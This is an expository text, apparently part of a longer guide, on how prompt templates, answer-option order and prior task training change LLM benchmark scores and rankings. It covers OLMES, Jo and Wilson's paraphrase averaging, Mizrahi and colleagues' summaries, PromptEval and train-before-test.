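The simplest policy is to test every model with the same published format. Gu and colleagues proposed OLMES, a standard for doing this, because developers' scores for the same test were not comparable. On ARC-Challenge, the Open LLM Leaderboard gave Llama2-13B 59.4% and Llama3-8B 60.2%, which makes them look about equally good. Meta's figures were 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources used 25 solved examples, but the leaderboard used cloze scoring and Meta put the options in the prompt.

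OLMES specifies the whole procedure for running ten multiple-choice tests. With a few exceptions, each prompt has "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" at the end. The same five solved examples come first, chosen by hand so that no answer letter is correct too often. The prompts and code are public, so anyone can test a new model and compare its scores with the published ones.

Testing in a single format favors models that handle that format well. OLMES addresses one case of this by running each model both with visible options and with cloze scoring, and counting the better result. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 models scored near chance with visible options but above chance with cloze scoring. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with visible options and 69.0% with cloze scoring.

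Counting the better of two scores slightly inflates the result for a model that is equally accurate both ways, but not for one that is clearly better one way. If an equally accurate model's two runs disagree on 30% of 1,000 questions, the higher score will be about 0.7 points too high on average.

The standard fixes all other choices, so a model trained on similarly formatted questions keeps any advantage from that training. Gu and colleagues found that scores were stable under small changes to the wording or the solved examples, but they expect larger differences with unusual answer symbols or randomly chosen examples. The standard also covers only multiple-choice tests and is mainly meant for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Not all researchers have adopted it since 2024. Zhang and colleagues cite it in the 2026 version of their paper but tested their own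 models with EleutherAI's Harness and no solved examples.

### The average over many phrasings

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a benchmark score is only evidence of capability, so an evaluator has to define capability before interpreting the score. In their simplest definition, a model's result on phrasing x of question i is

result = θ_i + s(x) + random error.

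Here θ_i is the model's capability on the question and s(x) is the effect of the phrasing. They assume that s(x) averages zero over all the natural ways to phrase the question, so the average result over those phrasings is θ_i. The average of θ_i over all questions is the model's overall capability. An ordinary benchmark has only one phrasing per question, and the same people usually write all the questions in the same style, so the phrasing effects may not cancel out.

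Jo and Wilson tested seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on eight tasks from LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard. For each question, they drew 20 phrasings from paraphrases collected by Mizrahi and colleagues, and they also shuffled any answer options. Accuracy on the original phrasing was up to 15 points above or below the average over the 20 phrasings, and the direction varied by model. On a rhyming task, for example, the original phrasing put a Llama model below its average and a Qwen model above its average.

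On a causal judgment task with the original phrasing, a smaller Qwen model beat the 7B one and Gemma 1B beat Gemma 4B. When accuracy was averaged over phrasings, the larger model led in both pairs, as Jo and Wilson say one would expect. This is only modest support for averaging, because the task has just 146 questions, which gives a single accuracy score a standard error of about 4 points, and because shuffling the answer options may have contributed to the change.

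The definition also depends on how often people would phrase a question in each way, which nobody knows. If the paraphrases have an average effect of δ, averaging over more of them leads to θ_i + δ instead of θ_i. Jo and Wilson argue that this is still an improvement when the paraphrases resemble natural phrasing more closely than the original does. The effect can change a ranking only if δ differs between models, since a shared δ cancels out. Jo and Wilson therefore describe paraphrasing as a check on robustness and don't claim that it recovers the truth.

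Jo and Wilson do not claim that average accuracy is the only valid definition of capability. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, accounts for the difficulty of each question, so two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates. In their tests, the two methods generally ranked the models in the same order.

Jo and Wilson argue that even using a benchmark as an engineering tool assumes that some variation is meaningful and the rest is noise. They are replying to the common objection that a simple score is good enough if it helps developers improve their models quickly. They ask evaluators to publish a card that states what a higher score means and which conditions they varied or held fixed. A leaderboard could include this information in a paragraph, whichever ranking it reports.

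Averaging also takes less computation than it seems to, because an evaluator can give each question a different template from the pool instead of running the whole test with every template. Mizrahi and colleagues did this for four OpenAI models, drawing a random paraphrase for each question and repeating the procedure 20 times.

The earlier formula for template error shows how much even one pass can achieve. If N questions are spread evenly over T templates, with one answer per question from each model, the variance of the gap is roughly

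A/N + B/T + C/N.

The earlier MMLU example assumed a template effect of 2 points and had a total standard error of 2.04 points with one template. Spreading the same questions over 100 templates would reduce that error to 0.43 points without any more answers. Both models must get the same template on the same question. However, the evaluator would learn too little about any single template to say which is best or worst.

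### The best template for each model

Mizrahi and colleagues propose three ways to summarize a model's scores over many instructions, and they recommend each for a different purpose. The highest score is for developers who will build one application around a fixed prompt and can search for a good one. The average is for those who develop language models and want to report how robust a new one is. The third combines the two, with scores expressed from 0 to 1:

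combined score = highest × (1 − (highest − average)).

They recommend the combined score for choosing a model for a platform with many uses, such as a chatbot, where both peak performance and reliability matter. In the opening example, A gets 0.70 × 1 = 0.700 and B gets 0.78 × 0.90 = 0.702. B wins narrowly, although one template lowers its score to 52. Anyone choosing a model for a platform that cannot tolerate such a failure should also check the lowest score.

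On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for first place by highest score, at 0.74. Their average scores were only 0.17 and 0.15, so their combined scores were about 0.32 and 0.30. On the vast majority of tasks, ranking models by their scores on the original instruction gave a different top three from ranking them by highest or average score.

Picking the highest of many scores also rewards luck. If a model answered 100 yes-or-no questions at random, guessing afresh under each of 240 instructions, its best score would be about 64%. A model that gave the same answers every time, 50 of them correct, would stay at 50%. Picking the best score raises the results of inconsistent models more, so it can change the ranking. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to test the chosen instruction on new questions, which removes this advantage.

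Their results suggest that evaluators don't need to check every paraphrase by hand. Removing the faulty ones barely changed the rankings under any of the three summaries, with an average tau of at least 0.948 between the rankings before and after. That figure excludes one LMENTRY task for which they suspect an error in the scoring program.

### Estimating many templates from few answers

Finding a model's best, worst or typical template normally requires running the model on all of them. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which estimates the scores for all the templates in a pool from a small share of the answers.

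For one model, picture a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. With 100 templates and 250 questions, about the size of an average MMLU subject, the grid has 25,000 cells. PromptEval samples a few cells so that every template and every question appears about equally often. In its basic version, it then fits this formula to the results:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j))).

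In this formula, θ_i measures how well template i works for the model, and β_j is the difficulty of question j. If θ_i is 1.2 and β_j is 0.2, the probability of a correct answer is 73%. An answer given under one template helps estimate the question's difficulty, which improves the predictions for the other templates. More elaborate versions also use features of the template, such as its colons and line breaks, or a numerical representation of its text.

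PromptEval fills the empty cells with predicted probabilities. If the evaluator collects 400 answers, each template has been used on only four questions. Suppose the model got three of the four right with one template, and the predictions for the other 246 questions average 0.70. The estimated score for that template is

(4 × 0.75 + 246 × 0.70)/250 = 0.701.

The four answers alone would give 75%, with a standard error of more than 20 points.

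Maia Polo and colleagues compared estimates made from 200 to 1,600 answers with the full results on MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMENTRY. They sorted the true and the estimated template scores from lowest to highest and averaged the differences between them. In general, every version of PromptEval had a smaller error than averaging the sampled answers. On MMLU, 200 answers, about 0.8% of an average grid, were usually enough to estimate the median template's score accurately, but the lowest and highest scores needed more. The researchers estimated that the whole evaluation takes as much computation as two to four ordinary runs with a single template.

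Nearly all of each estimate comes from predictions, so its accuracy depends on the formula. The formula assumes that a good template helps on every question in the same way. A template that causes a model to make mistakes only on questions with numbers violates this assumption, and four answers per template may be too few to reveal this.

The method would let a leaderboard publish several rankings with a moderate amount of computation. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what a skilled prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th for users with no experience of writing prompts. A leaderboard could apply the same method to an LLM judge's instructions. When the researchers tried 100 prompts for a judge that compared four similar models, 36% of them changed the ranking.

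Their MMLU results also show that a leaderboard listing only overall MMLU scores has less need for many templates than one that ranks models by subject. They tested 15 open models with 100 templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest average score over the 57 subjects with every template. Within single subjects, most models scored around 10 points higher on average with their best template than with their worst, and the best templates differed between models.

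### Averaging over option orders

Rotating the options reduces the effect of selection bias more than changing the template does, because a new template leaves the correct answer in the same position. With four options, the evaluator asks each question in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, where the letters stand for the original option texts and the printed labels stay in place. The correct answer appears once in each position, and the model's score for the question is the share of its four answers that are right.

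Rotating the answer options through every position requires four times as many answers, or 56,168 for all of MMLU. Using all 24 possible orders would require 337,008. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, a full rotation requires up to ten times the original number. Rotation is also an incomplete test of option order, because most options keep the same neighbors.

A method that takes less compute is to pick one rotation at random for each question and use it for all models. This spreads the correct answers roughly evenly over the positions without adding model runs, although position still affects individual questions.

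Either method should matter more for individual subjects than for MMLU as a whole, because correct answers are spread fairly evenly across the answer positions in the full test but not in some subjects.

An evaluator can instead average the model's probabilities for each option over the four rotations and score only the final choice. This can correct a biased answer, but the score then reflects four queries per question, and a user who asks once may get a worse result.

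### Training every model before the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one model family may seem better than another only because its developers trained it more on tasks like those in the test. They propose training all the models on the same task data before comparing them. Zhang and colleagues applied this idea, which they call train-before-test, to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model on each benchmark's training questions, used separate validation questions to choose the best version, and then ran the test. This produced 1,464 trained models.

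Rankings from different benchmarks agreed much more after the training. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite order fell from about 24% to 12%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

These comparisons are between benchmarks, not templates, so they don't show that trained models keep their order when the prompt changes. Training would plausibly help, because it makes all the models familiar with the benchmark's format. But agreement between rankings doesn't prove that the new order is more accurate. Training could also erase real differences between the released models, and the rankings would then agree because they all reflect general strength.

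The main objection is that the method ranks models by how well they could perform after further training, rather than by how well they perform now. In one of the question-answering rankings that Zhang and colleagues plot, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B rises from 24th place to 4th after training. The higher rank is useful to someone who plans to train the model further, but anyone who uses it as released gets the version that ranked 24th. Zhang and colleagues accept this distinction and recommend their method as a supplement to direct testing.

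Direct scores can mislead people choosing a base model to develop further. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that base models' accuracy on common knowledge tests correlated only weakly with their results on HealthBench, an open-ended medical benchmark, after instruction tuning.

The method is also hard to apply to many newer benchmarks, which have no training questions, and to some commercial models, whose providers do not easily allow customers to train them. Which training data is used can matter as much as which template is used. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on the source.

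They propose a version that needs no training set. The model is first trained on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It is then trained on the test questions without the answer key, and a program rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's own answers. Using a different first question changed the result by less than 1%. With this method, rankings on two mathematics benchmarks became more consistent.

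In published results, models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B led that base model by an average of 27 points, but the lead nearly vanished after this training. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. This matters to a researcher judging a new training method, but a user choosing between the released models still benefits from the 27-point lead.

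### What a reader can do with a published ranking

Most leaderboards give one score per model, and readers can't rerun the test. They can still compare the gap between two models with the known effect of changing the template on scores. That effect has to be measured on a similar test, because it is smaller on all of MMLU than on one subject.

Maia Polo and colleagues found a spread of about 10 points between templates within subjects. If template scores follow a normal distribution, the range over 100 templates is about five standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 2 points. For two models with unrelated template preferences, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. On a subject with 250 questions, a fifth of which only one of the two models answers correctly, the choice of questions adds another 2.8 points of error. The combined standard error is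 about 4 points, so a lead measured with one template should be about twice that, or 8 points, to be reliable. With a rank set based only on the questions, a lead of 5.5 points would be enough.

A second check is to see whether the models keep the same order when the benchmark's format changes. Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge scores that illustrate this.

| Source of the scores | MPT-7B | Falcon-7B | Llama2-7B |
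|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 47.7 | 47.9 | 53.1 |
| Llama 2 paper | 42.6 | 42.4 | 45.9 |
| OLMo paper | 46.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| OLMES | 45.7 | 49.7 | 54.2 |

Llama2-7B leads in all four rows, although its lead over Falcon-7B varies from 1.0 to 5.2 points. MPT-7B and Falcon-7B change places in the Llama 2 paper, so their order is unsettled. The setups differ in the number of solved examples and the correction for answer length, but they all use cloze scoring. Finding the same order on a test that shows the models the answer options, or on one in which they write out their answers, would be better evidence that the order will hold in use.
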